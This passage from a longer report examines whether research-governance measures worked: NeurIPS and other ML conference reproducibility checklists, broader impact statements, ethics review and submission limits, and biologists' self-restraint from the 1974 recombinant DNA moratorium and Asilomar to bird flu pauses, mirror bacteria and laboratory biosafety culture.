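Nosek and colleagues checked 90 psychology journals against ten standards for openness. For a typical standard, 83 percent of the journals had no written policy that qualified.

Staff at *Psychological Science* now compare each preregistration with the finished paper and publish a list of the differences. For many papers, they also rerun the statistics before publication. Clearer Thinking found serious errors in three of the studies it examined, and suspects that a check like this would have caught the errors in at least two.

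## Before and after new rules at machine learning conferences

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced three measures to make its papers easier to reproduce. Under a new policy, the conference expected, but did not require, authors to release the code for papers on new algorithms by the deadline for the final version. Authors also had to fill in a checklist, both at submission and with the final version, on whether their paper described things like the hardware they had used and how much their results varied. Finally, the conference held a reproduction challenge, in which volunteers picked accepted papers and tried to get the same results.

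The organizers' report, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), found that fewer than half of the papers at the 2018 meeting came with code, compared with 74.4 percent in 2019. Reviewers answering a survey said they had received code with a paper 5,298 times, looked at it 2,255 times and found it useful 1,315 times, although under the policy they were not expected to use it.

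The checklist did less well. Only 34 percent of reviewers said the answers to it helped them evaluate the paper. For 36 percent of submissions, authors said error bars didn't apply to their results, although only 9 percent of submissions were mainly theoretical. When authors reported submitting code, at least one reviewer confirmed it in 71.5 percent of cases. In the challenge, volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 of about 1,430 accepted papers, often as a course project, and 84 of their reports went through review.

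Pineau and colleagues wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the measures had improved the papers. Because the conference introduced all three at once, the rise in code sharing could have come from any of them, or from something else. Code sharing reached 67 percent at ICML the same year without a checklist, though ICML told authors that available code would count in its decisions.

### What changed after the checklists

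*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covers 56,800 papers published from 2014 to 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. The researchers used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer questions about each paper, such as whether it gave access to code. To check the answers, they read 160 randomly chosen papers themselves. Gemini's answers matched theirs about code for 93 percent of these papers and about hardware for 97.5 percent.

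Among papers that reported experiments, the share offering code rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 69 percent in 2024, and the share using public data rose from 68 to 91 percent. The figure for code is based only on what authors wrote, because Gemini did not open any links to check that the code was there.

NeurIPS was the first of the five conferences to adopt a checklist, so it has the most years of data after adoption. Coakley and colleagues fitted one straight line to the yearly figures before 2019 and another to those from 2019 on. The table shows how fast each item was rising, in percentage points per year.

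| What the paper reports | On the 2019 checklist? | 2014–2018 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | Yes | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Open datasets | Yes | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| How the data was split | Yes | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Hardware | Yes | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Software versions | Yes | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Experiment setup | Yes | −0.8 | 3.1 |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm) | No | −0.9 | 0.6 |

Code sharing was already growing by about 5 percentage points a year, and it continued at that rate. The share of papers naming their hardware rose by 59 points between 2019 and 2024 on the new trend line, compared with the roughly 4 points expected at the old rate.

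The most likely explanation is that some requests are easier to meet than others. Naming a graphics chip takes one sentence, and many authors who left it out had probably just not thought of it, so a reminder was enough. Releasing code takes much more work and helps rivals, and a question on a form changes neither. In the *PLOS ONE* trial of a checklist for animal research, the one item that clearly improved was the description of the animals' living conditions, which was also easy to add.

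Papers might have mentioned hardware more often anyway, because models were growing and chips mattered more. ICLR is a useful comparison because it covers much the same kind of research. In 2022 it introduced only an optional reproducibility statement, with guidance that didn't ask about hardware, and the statement is still optional for 2027. Hardware reporting at ICLR rose by 1.6 points a year before the guidance and 2.2 points after it. If larger models were the main cause, ICLR papers should have changed about as much as NeurIPS papers did.

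That comparison is the best evidence that the NeurIPS checklist had an effect, but results from two other conferences weaken it. AAAI and IJCAI began asking about hardware in 2021, and reporting then rose by only 1.9 and 1.2 points a year, so asking is not always enough. At ICML, reporting rose by 7.4 points a year after a checklist arrived in 2023, but that trend rests on just two years. NeurIPS has had authors include the checklist in the submitted paper since 2021, which may lead them to take it more seriously. Including it may also have inflated the count slightly, if Gemini sometimes mistook the form's wording for a description of the hardware.

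Coakley and colleagues made 35 before-and-after comparisons across all five conferences and seven items. The trend became steeper in 15 of them, no more than expected by chance. Separating out the items that a conference never asked about makes little difference. The trend steepened in 12 of the 26 comparisons where the conference had asked about the item and in 3 of the 9 where it hadn't.

However, comparing slopes can miss a sudden jump. Suppose 40 percent of papers share code in 2018 and the figure is rising by 5 points a year. If a new rule immediately adds another 15 points, the figure reaches 60 percent in 2019 and 65 percent in 2020. The rule worked, but the slope is still 5. The organizers' figures for NeurIPS, which rose from under half to 74.4 percent in a year, look like such a jump. The test also works poorly for rules about things most papers already do. With 91 percent of papers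 using public data, that figure can't keep rising quickly, whatever is on the form.

Checklists probably didn't cause the long rise in code sharing, which began years before they were introduced, but one checklist probably led authors to name the hardware they used. Neither conclusion is certain, because researchers choose where to submit and the conferences changed in other ways over the same years.

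### How the 64 percent estimate was made

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers that others could reproduce rose from 28 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. By "reproduce" they mean that another team following the paper's documentation would reach the same conclusions, even if it had to write its own code. They took the success rates from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, in which Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. Coakley and colleagues didn't try to reproduce any papers themselves for this estimate.

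Gundersen's team spent up to 40 hours on each paper and did not contact the authors. It at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data (86 percent) and five of the 15 that shared only data (33 percent). In 2024, 64 percent of papers shared both, and another 27 percent used public data but didn't share code. The estimate is therefore 0.64 × 86 + 0.27 × 33, or about 64 percent. It counts the remaining 9 percent, which used private data, as not reproducible.

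Success rates from so few papers are very uncertain. The likely range is about 49 to 97 percent for papers with code and data, and 15 to 58 percent for papers with data only. The estimate for 2024 would be 35 percent if both true rates were at the bottom of their ranges, and 78 percent if both were at the top.

"At least partly" is also a broad category. It includes a paper for which only one of the eight experiments the team completed agreed with the original. The team finished every experiment for only three of the 22 papers, and a paper could count as a full success if the few experiments the team did finish all agreed. Counting only full successes, the rates were 5 of 7 and 1 of 15, which would put the estimate at about 12 percent for 2014 and a little under half for 2024.

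The estimate still rises under either definition, because papers with code did better and more papers now include it. But researchers who share code may also do more careful work, so persuading everyone else to share might help less than the calculation implies. The 22 papers are also old, and many methods from 2012 run on an ordinary computer, whereas few outsiders can afford to retrain a large model from 2024.

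Gundersen and colleagues reproduced none of the five papers whose dataset didn't match the version available online, and none of the four that didn't explain how the data was split for training and testing. Messy or incomplete code didn't seem to matter much, as long as they could read it. Checklists haven't reliably fixed the problem with data. At the four conferences other than NeurIPS, the share of papers explaining how they split their data fell after the new checklist or guidance, although Gemini was less accurate on this question than on most others.

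### Did code sharing fall in 2025?

*Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) reports that code sharing has begun to decline. The study covers 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. The researchers used a language model to pick the link in each paper that was most likely to lead to its code. They then tried to download the code and used the language model to check whether it included a program for training or testing the paper's model.

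The study describes a marked decline at every conference in 2025. Its detailed counts support a decline for training code, which others need to rebuild a model from scratch, but not for code in general. The table gives the percentage of papers with training code and with any code, calculated from those counts.

| Conference | Training or test code, 2024 | Training or test code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
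|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46 | 44 | 43 | 39 |
| ICLR | 53 | 53 | 49 | 47 |
| ICML | 44 | 44 | 41 | 39 |
| NeurIPS | 51 | 49 | 47 | 36 |

At ICCV, which meets every other year, the share with either kind of code fell from 48 percent in 2023 to 41 percent in 2025, and the share with training code fell from 46 to 35 percent.

The NeurIPS figures for 2025 look unreliable. In the study's data, 1,927 papers have training code, 2,079 have test code and 2,608 have at least one of the two. That combined total is 25 percent above the larger count. In 2024 it was only 8 percent above, because most papers that have one kind of code also have the other. If 2025 had followed the same pattern, about 42 percent of papers would have some code, instead of 49 percent.

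The number of NeurIPS links that failed to download also more than doubled, from 858 to 2,067. The checklist may be partly responsible. The number of NeurIPS papers with no web links fell from 684 in 2023 to two in 2024, probably because published papers now include the checklist, which links to the conference's code guidelines. If the language model sometimes identified that link as the paper's code, it would have missed real code elsewhere in the paper.

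Some authors may also just have been late finishing their code. The researchers looked up citations in January 2026. If they downloaded the code around then, authors who presented at NeurIPS in December 2025 had only had a few weeks to tidy it up. Repeating the downloads a year later would show how much of the fall was due to delay.

The two studies also differ on the share of papers with code in 2024. Coakley and colleagues found code in 69 percent of papers with experiments. Hicsonmez and colleagues found it in 49 percent of all papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three conferences both studies cover. Part of the gap comes from the different mix of conferences and the theoretical papers that Coakley's team left out. Coakley's team also counted code that authors said was in the supplementary files, while the other study looked only for links. But some of the gap must be missing code. A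 program that reads only the paper would count a link to a repository containing only a "coming soon" notice as open code, while one that downloads the files would not.

In terms of the four levels of change, Coakley's figure is closer to formal compliance and the lower figure is closer to actual practice. To narrow the gap with little effort, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that a reviewer check before the conference opens that each link leads to real code. Software could do most of the checking. They don't propose making code compulsory, because they doubt conferences would agree to it.

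### Statements about possible harm

For its 2020 meeting, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. This was a large change, since almost none of the earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned possible harms.

The statement didn't count toward the page limit, and researchers with theoretical papers could say that it didn't apply to them. The rules on rejection were confusing. The conference said in its guidance that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, but said in its call for papers that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

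Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest read only "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on analyzing the kind of issues it discussed. In about 10 percent of papers, the authors effectively declined to write a statement; the share was 25 percent for theory papers and 2 percent for applications papers.

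Ashurst's team counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" to see whether authors wrote about harms as well as benefits. Words meaning "positive" appeared in 90 percent of statements and words meaning "negative" in 80 percent. This measure is crude because an author can use a negative word without naming any specific harm, or describe a harm without using one of those words.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos instead read 300 of the statements closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Bias or fairness came up in 24 percent, privacy in 19 percent, the environment in 10 percent and jobs in 6 percent. These figures include benefits, such as a method that protects privacy, so fewer statements named a harm in each area. Efficiency was the most common topic, at 30 percent, and authors often treated it as good in itself without saying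 whom it would help.

Some authors named specific risks. One team designed an algorithm to plan the work of community health workers, and warned that it might encourage health services to replace the workers with automated calls. Others described only benefits, or added a sentence at the end about possible misuse by criminals or armies. One statement included the claim that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research".

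*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper that year. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and more than 75 percent of them believed reviewers had ignored it. Some respondents valued the exercise because it made them think about the effects of their work. Others said they weren't qualified to judge those effects, or resented the extra task. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The sample was small, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer.

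The requirement clearly changed what papers contained, but it is much less likely to have changed the research, because someone who spends an hour on a statement just before the deadline has already finished the project. Authors also had little reason to be frank, since a serious discussion of harm might have led a reviewer to flag the paper and a bland paragraph carried no such risk.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. The organizers of the 2021 meeting had surveyed authors and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed these issues. The organizers replaced the statement with a checklist covering many aspects of responsible research, including whether a paper discussed any potential negative effects on society. The checklist question emphasized harms, which the 2020 rule hadn't, but the discussion now had to share space with everything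 else, because authors got one extra page for all the new requirements and could use it for other things.

Ashurst and colleagues think one year was too short for a fair test, since authors had little guidance and few examples to follow. In the survey, 92 percent of respondents said examples would help. The change also made progress harder to measure, because researchers can no longer collect discussions of harm just by searching for a heading.

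### Ethics review

In 2020 NeurIPS also introduced ethics review, in which reviewers flag papers that raise ethical concerns and people with expertise in ethics examine them. The program chairs later reported that 13 of more than 9,000 submissions had gone through this review and that the conference had rejected four of the 13 on ethical grounds.

NeurIPS has kept this basic design. Ethics reviewers comment on flagged papers, and the authors can reply. Ethics reviewers can't reject papers, but the program chairs can in extreme cases. In 2023 the conference adopted a code of ethics as a common standard for authors and reviewers. The checklist asks authors whether their research follows it.

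Four rejections in a year could mean that few papers had serious ethical problems, or that reviewers with no training in ethics missed them. Ethics review may also have discouraged some authors from submitting, and their papers would not appear in a count of rejections. A conference could estimate how many problems flagging misses by sending a random sample of unflagged papers to its ethics reviewers. But ethics review would still happen after the research is done, and authors can post a rejected paper online the same day.

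### Limits on submissions

More recent rules respond to the growing number of papers. ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions for its 2027 meeting. The limit is one for people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field, though they have had the least chance to show whether their work is good. The organizers describe the policy as a way to "rate-limit" submissions and acknowledge that researchers have strong feelings on both sides.

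STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has more ambitious rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

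The conference also makes submissions public, with the authors' names on them. The previous year, STOC's *General Information* for 2026 told authors to leave out their names. Naming authors removes the protection of anonymous review, but it gives them a reason not to submit work they can't defend, because their colleagues can see what they submit. arXiv once relied on the same concern for reputation.

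The two previous meetings each drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665. The new rules didn't stop the number from growing, but it might have grown more without them. A limit of five affects only unusually productive authors, and recording a video takes little time compared with writing a paper. Making submissions public may have attracted some, since authors get their names on a result before it is reviewed.

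The number of submissions is also a poor measure of whether the rules worked, because the committee wanted authors to understand their papers. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and a short video might not reveal that. Live questions would be a better test. The committee could ask a random sample of authors the same questions and see whether those with convincing videos also gave convincing answers.

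## Biologists' attempts to govern their own dangerous research

Conference rules apply to finished research. In the 1970s, biologists went further and asked one another not to begin certain experiments.

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and described a planned experiment to the class. Berg's group studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and Mertz wanted to copy its genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene to people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he postponed the experiment after consulting colleagues.

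Mertz later found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz might have become the first person to clone a gene, but she destroyed the molecules she had made.

Because Berg's laboratory held back alone, it lost credit to others that didn't. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used her method to copy bacterial genes. Then John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with them to copy frog genes in bacteria without telling Berg, who was upset to lose the discovery. Neither project was the experiment Berg had put off, since both avoided tumor viruses.

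### The 1974 moratorium

When Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973, some of the audience were alarmed at how easy it was. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 his committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert genes from animal viruses. The committee asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and it called an international meeting for early 1975.

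The moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Grace (2015) agrees in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for an institute concerned with the risks of AI. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this conclusion rests mainly on the lack of reported breaches. But a university scientist had little to gain from a secret experiment, because publishing it would have revealed the breach.

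Some researchers gave up work of their own. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop experiments he had already started. David Baltimore, who signed the letter, set aside polio studies that used the new technique.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975, and 16 journalists attended. Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH when it issued its guidelines, describes the meeting in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Specialists in bacteria, viruses and animal cells each worried that outsiders would restrict their field. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without strict categories of risk. Berg, Watson and another organizer, Maxine Singer, all noticed that scientists tended to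 think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous.

On the last evening, law professor Roger Dworkin described how the scientists and their universities could be held liable if someone was hurt. The organizers then stayed up writing a statement that let most experiments resume under precautions matched to their risk, and barred a few. Berg had hoped to avoid a formal vote the next morning, but participants insisted on one. Only four or five voted against the statement, including Watson and Cohen.

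That near-unanimity may be misleading. Grace cites a later history, based on Cohen's and Boyer's accounts, in which scientists at the meeting were afraid to say what they thought or vote accordingly. If so, some conformed because they expected disapproval. However, Cohen himself voted no and had his own reasons to resent the process.

### The guidelines and a breach

The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective suits. They also set a level of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive. Grace reports that these strains later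 proved hardier than their designers had believed.

By then the public had joined the debate. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor held hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory, and the city council imposed its own three-month moratorium. A board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, heard more than 100 hours of testimony before recommending that the work go ahead under rules based on the NIH's. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but none became law.

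Early in 1977, a UCSF team racing to clone the insulin gene broke NIH guidelines. A postdoctoral researcher used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, which he thought the NIH had cleared, but the agency had only approved it and not yet certified it for use. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the experiment created no hazard and that the researchers claimed to have destroyed the material as soon as they realized their mistake. But Yi, drawing on a report the university later sent to the NIH, writes that the team learned of the breach on February 4, kept working with the clones, and destroyed them only later.

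The NIH found out when a reporter from *Science* called. Other scientists had become suspicious because the team had finished so quickly, while a Harvard group doing similar work under the same rules was taking much longer. A visiting observer in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". By Merton's test of indignation, the guidelines had become a norm for the researchers who complained, but perhaps not for the young scientists competing to finish first.

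A paper for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission lists another breach, in which researchers ran experiments at Harvard without the required agreement with the NIH.

In February 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of that year, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

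### Three ways to remember Asilomar

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos, one of the meeting's organizers, told them that people remember the conference in three competing ways. Some see it as a model of self-government, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as a self-serving effort by an elite to escape outside regulation.

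Supporters of the first view can point out that the scientists raised the alarm about their own work, gave up experiments and let journalists watch them argue. The rules were also flexible enough to change as evidence came in. But because the feared organisms never appeared, nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked. In Grace's example, dangerous organisms escape once a month and the rules halve the chance of an outbreak. If an outbreak would cause stomach aches, the rules prevent half the harm, but if it would destroy civilization, they only delay that by about a month.

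Watson became the best-known advocate of the second view. He called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and later complained that the rules had delayed his own experiments by a couple of years. Biologists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

The good outcome doesn't prove that the caution was a mistake, because in 1974 nobody could quantify the risk and ordinary laboratory practice was poor. Many of the biochemists entering the field had little training in handling microbes, and some still drew up liquids by mouth. After a meeting in 1973, Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill. The rules forced such laboratories to learn basic safety, which was useful whatever the risks of recombinant DNA.

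### The patent

The third view is based on who took part in the conference and what they discussed. Berg chose the guests. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but decided not to. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that biologists shouldn't settle these questions alone, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. At the opening session, Baltimore ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses.

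Money was another subject that participants mostly avoided. On June 24, 1974, Cohen described his and Boyer's method to Stanford's licensing office as an invention. A month later, the moratorium letter appeared with both men's signatures. Stanford applied for a patent that November, while the moratorium was in force. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had each written a paper with Cohen and Boyer, refused to sign away their claims to be inventors, and Morrow wrote to Berg about it in January 1975.

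Two weeks before the Asilomar conference, the head of Stanford's licensing office wrote in a memo that the university was seeking a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Berg feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety, and most researchers in the field didn't yet know about the application. At the conference, Helling asked Cohen about the application, and by Helling's account Cohen refused to discuss it. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

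The patent shows that some of those involved had a financial interest they didn't disclose. It is weaker evidence that they designed the moratorium to protect that interest. Stanford applied when it did because the legal deadline was about to pass. Berg, who led the moratorium, had reservations about patenting academic work, and Cohen voted against the rules that the patent supposedly needed. Stanford's lawyer said that neither inventor would profit personally, though Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

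Stanford later argued that the patent would improve safety because the university could require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that this worked. Genentech was the first to make human insulin partly because it built an artificial gene, while the guidelines covered natural ones.

The three views can all be partly right, since scientists can act responsibly, overestimate a danger and protect their own freedom at the same time. The third view is most convincing about the conference's agenda. According to Cobb, Baltimore had ruled weapons out of the discussion, and members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons program that their country had just begun. Discussing weapons would probably not have helped. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, came into effect on March 26, 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025,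 *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), and it didn't stop the Soviet program either.

### Why did the moratorium hold?

One explanation is that very few people could do the work. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that this made it possible to keep things "under control". Researchers also depended on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme used to cut DNA, and scientists who phoned Berg for supplies had to tell him what they were planning.

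But a small field doesn't ensure that everyone will comply. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compares the moratorium with an attempt in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. Few laboratories could do that work either, yet Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results.

A second explanation is that the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. That helps explain why laboratories followed the guidelines after 1976, but as Grace points out, nobody enforced the moratorium, though scientists may have worried about offending a future funder. The UCSF case shows that the NIH could miss a breach even under the guidelines. Grace also reports that companies followed the guidelines without being required to, apparently because they faced social pressure, had strong incentives, and had more money to spend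 on safety.

The threat of legislation came too late to explain much about the moratorium, since the bills in Congress date from 1977 and 1978. It probably mattered more at Asilomar. Cobb thinks participants accepted rules because they feared the government would impose harsher ones, and the lawyers' warnings on the last evening heightened that fear. The threat may also have kept the guidelines strict. The NIH relaxed them in the same year the bills lost support, but by then it also had several years of reassuring evidence.

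The moratorium was also short and narrow. It lasted about seven months and covered two kinds of experiment, and a meeting to review it had been promised from the start. A scientist who waited lost little, especially if rivals were waiting too. The insulin race was different because the rules had no fixed end and the winner could expect a valuable product. Since the restrictions lasted longer as the money at stake grew, we can't tell from this history which change did more to weaken restraint.

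The moratorium most plausibly held because it was short and because a secret breach would have been hard to profit from. The NIH's money probably mattered more after the moratorium ended.

### Pausing bird flu research

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both teams wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. Critics feared that an accident, or someone copying the work, could cause one.

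On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to a year. As in 1974, the field was small, the pause was voluntary, and no one is known to have broken it. But the two leading teams already had their results and published them during the pause, so they gave up less than Berg had. The pause ended without agreement on whether anyone should do these experiments. Researchers in countries that had decided on safety conditions resumed work, while those with US funding waited for new rules.

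In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This halted 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them.

A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful. He also gave his science office 120 days to replace the policy. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that July, but the science office missed its September deadline.

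Funding rules can stop a project quickly, but they don't reach work that someone else pays for. They also don't require researchers to agree that the work is too dangerous, and after more than a decade of pauses, virologists and their critics still disagree about whether it is. Cobb writes that gain-of-function research was not discussed at the 2025 Asilomar meeting, even though the organizers had specifically raised it as a topic.

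### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create such bacteria without compelling evidence of safety, and that funders should make clear that they won't support the attempt. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

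One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had worked toward a mirror cell. Like Berg, she and some of her co-authors were warning against their own research. But Berg's committee dealt with experiments that scientists could already do, while Adamala and her co-authors thought in 2024 that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away.

That makes restraint easier, because no company has a product to protect and no laboratory is about to beat its rivals. Cobb concludes that a technology should be debated before it is commercialized. The campaign has continued at scientific meetings, including the one at Asilomar in 2025, where mirror life was a main theme. Participants there produced 27 public statements, some about mirror life and synthetic cells. Each statement needed the support of only about 30 of the 300 people present, so it doesn't show what most of them thought.

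Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, so their absence doesn't show that the campaign against them is working. A better measure would be how many funders have ruled out paying for them and how many laboratories have dropped projects leading toward them.

### Comparing a handful of cases

Human embryo editing is a useful comparison because restraint failed. *Trust in Science* notes that the debate in 2015 followed the same path as in the 1970s, from informal talks to a published call for a ban on some uses and then a larger conference. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Many laboratories could use the technique by then, so restraint would fail if even one of them went ahead.

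| Case | What researchers were asked to give up | Who could enforce it | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic research, 1939 | Publishing results | Nobody | No |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment, for seven months | Nobody | No known breach |
| NIH guidelines, from 1976 | Speed and convenience | NIH, for its grantees | Mostly, with some breaches |
| Bird flu pause, 2012–13 | One line of research, for a year | Nobody | No known breach |
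| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Federal money for some experiments | US government | Yes, with exemptions |
| Embryo editing, from 2015 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | National governments, where they had laws | No |
| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Something nobody can do yet | Mainly funders | Too early to tell |

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. The 1974 moratorium shows that a short pause can hold without enforcement, and the physicists' failure shows that a small field doesn't guarantee success. But the seven cases in the table are too few to show how much each condition matters, because the four conditions proposed to explain the moratorium can be present or absent in 16 combinations. The cases also differ in other ways, such as how much money was at stake and whether a breach would become public.

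The list is probably also biased toward appeals that scientists heeded. Asilomar became famous enough that AI researchers met there in 2017 to write principles for their own field, whereas an appeal that colleagues ignored may have left little more than a letter in a journal. A fairer test would involve finding every published call for scientists to hold back, including the forgotten ones, and checking how their colleagues responded.

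## What happens when laboratories and hospitals try to build a safety culture

Early in 2014, a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, accidentally contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with a deadly strain and sent it to a poultry laboratory. Staff there avoided exposure only because they worked under stricter conditions than mild flu requires. In June, CDC staff tried to kill anthrax bacteria with a procedure that nobody had validated for anthrax, then moved the samples to a less secure laboratory. This may have exposed 75 colleagues to the bacteria, though nobody fell ill. In July, workers clearing out a cold room at the National Institutes of Health found six vials of smallpox in a box from the 1950s, two of which still held live virus.

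The White House told federal laboratories to pause to review their safety, and asked two committees for longer-term reforms. The committees recommended 33 actions. Some were meant to promote a "culture of responsibility", because staff might have prevented the accidents by following existing procedures. The plan was to add ethics to safety training, including how research misconduct can harm society.

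In *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, Haines and Gronvall (2023) found that by 2022 the government had carried out 16 of the recommendations, partly carried out 11 and ignored six. Neither the federal rules on dangerous pathogens nor the official guidance on training specifically required ethics training. There was also no anonymous system for reporting accidents without punishment, like the one US pilots use, and no lasting program of research on which precautions work.

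Haines and Gronvall searched regulations, official websites and news reports, so they measured what the government had adopted, not how laboratories behaved. A laboratory can teach ethics without being required to, and a requirement doesn't guarantee good teaching. The CDC staff also wouldn't have learned from ethics training which procedure kills anthrax. They might have learned it from research on precautions, and one estimate put the cost of starting a program of such research at $10 million.

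### Precautions, test scores and promises

*The Biosafety Research Road Map* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) looked for the evidence behind common precautions and often found little. Laboratories usually recertify their safety cabinets (ventilated enclosures for handling pathogens) once a year, but nobody has established the best interval. Some laboratories make staff shower on leaving even where contamination is unlikely. Instructions conflict on the order for taking off protective gear. Staff often follow a procedure because "it's always been done this way".

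These precautions may still work, but a laboratory where everyone follows the rules could be putting its effort into the wrong precautions. Blacksell and colleagues warn that unsound procedures can give staff a false sense of security.

Studies of biosafety programs have mostly measured things that are easier to observe than infections. *Strengthening Biorisk Management Capacities in Burkina Faso* (Dama, Orelle and colleagues, 2022) reports on ten public laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Fifteen staff took a five-day course, and their test scores rose from a range of 33 to 89 percent to a range of 80 to 100 percent. The tests measured knowledge, which comes before any of the four levels of change, since people can know a rule and ignore it.

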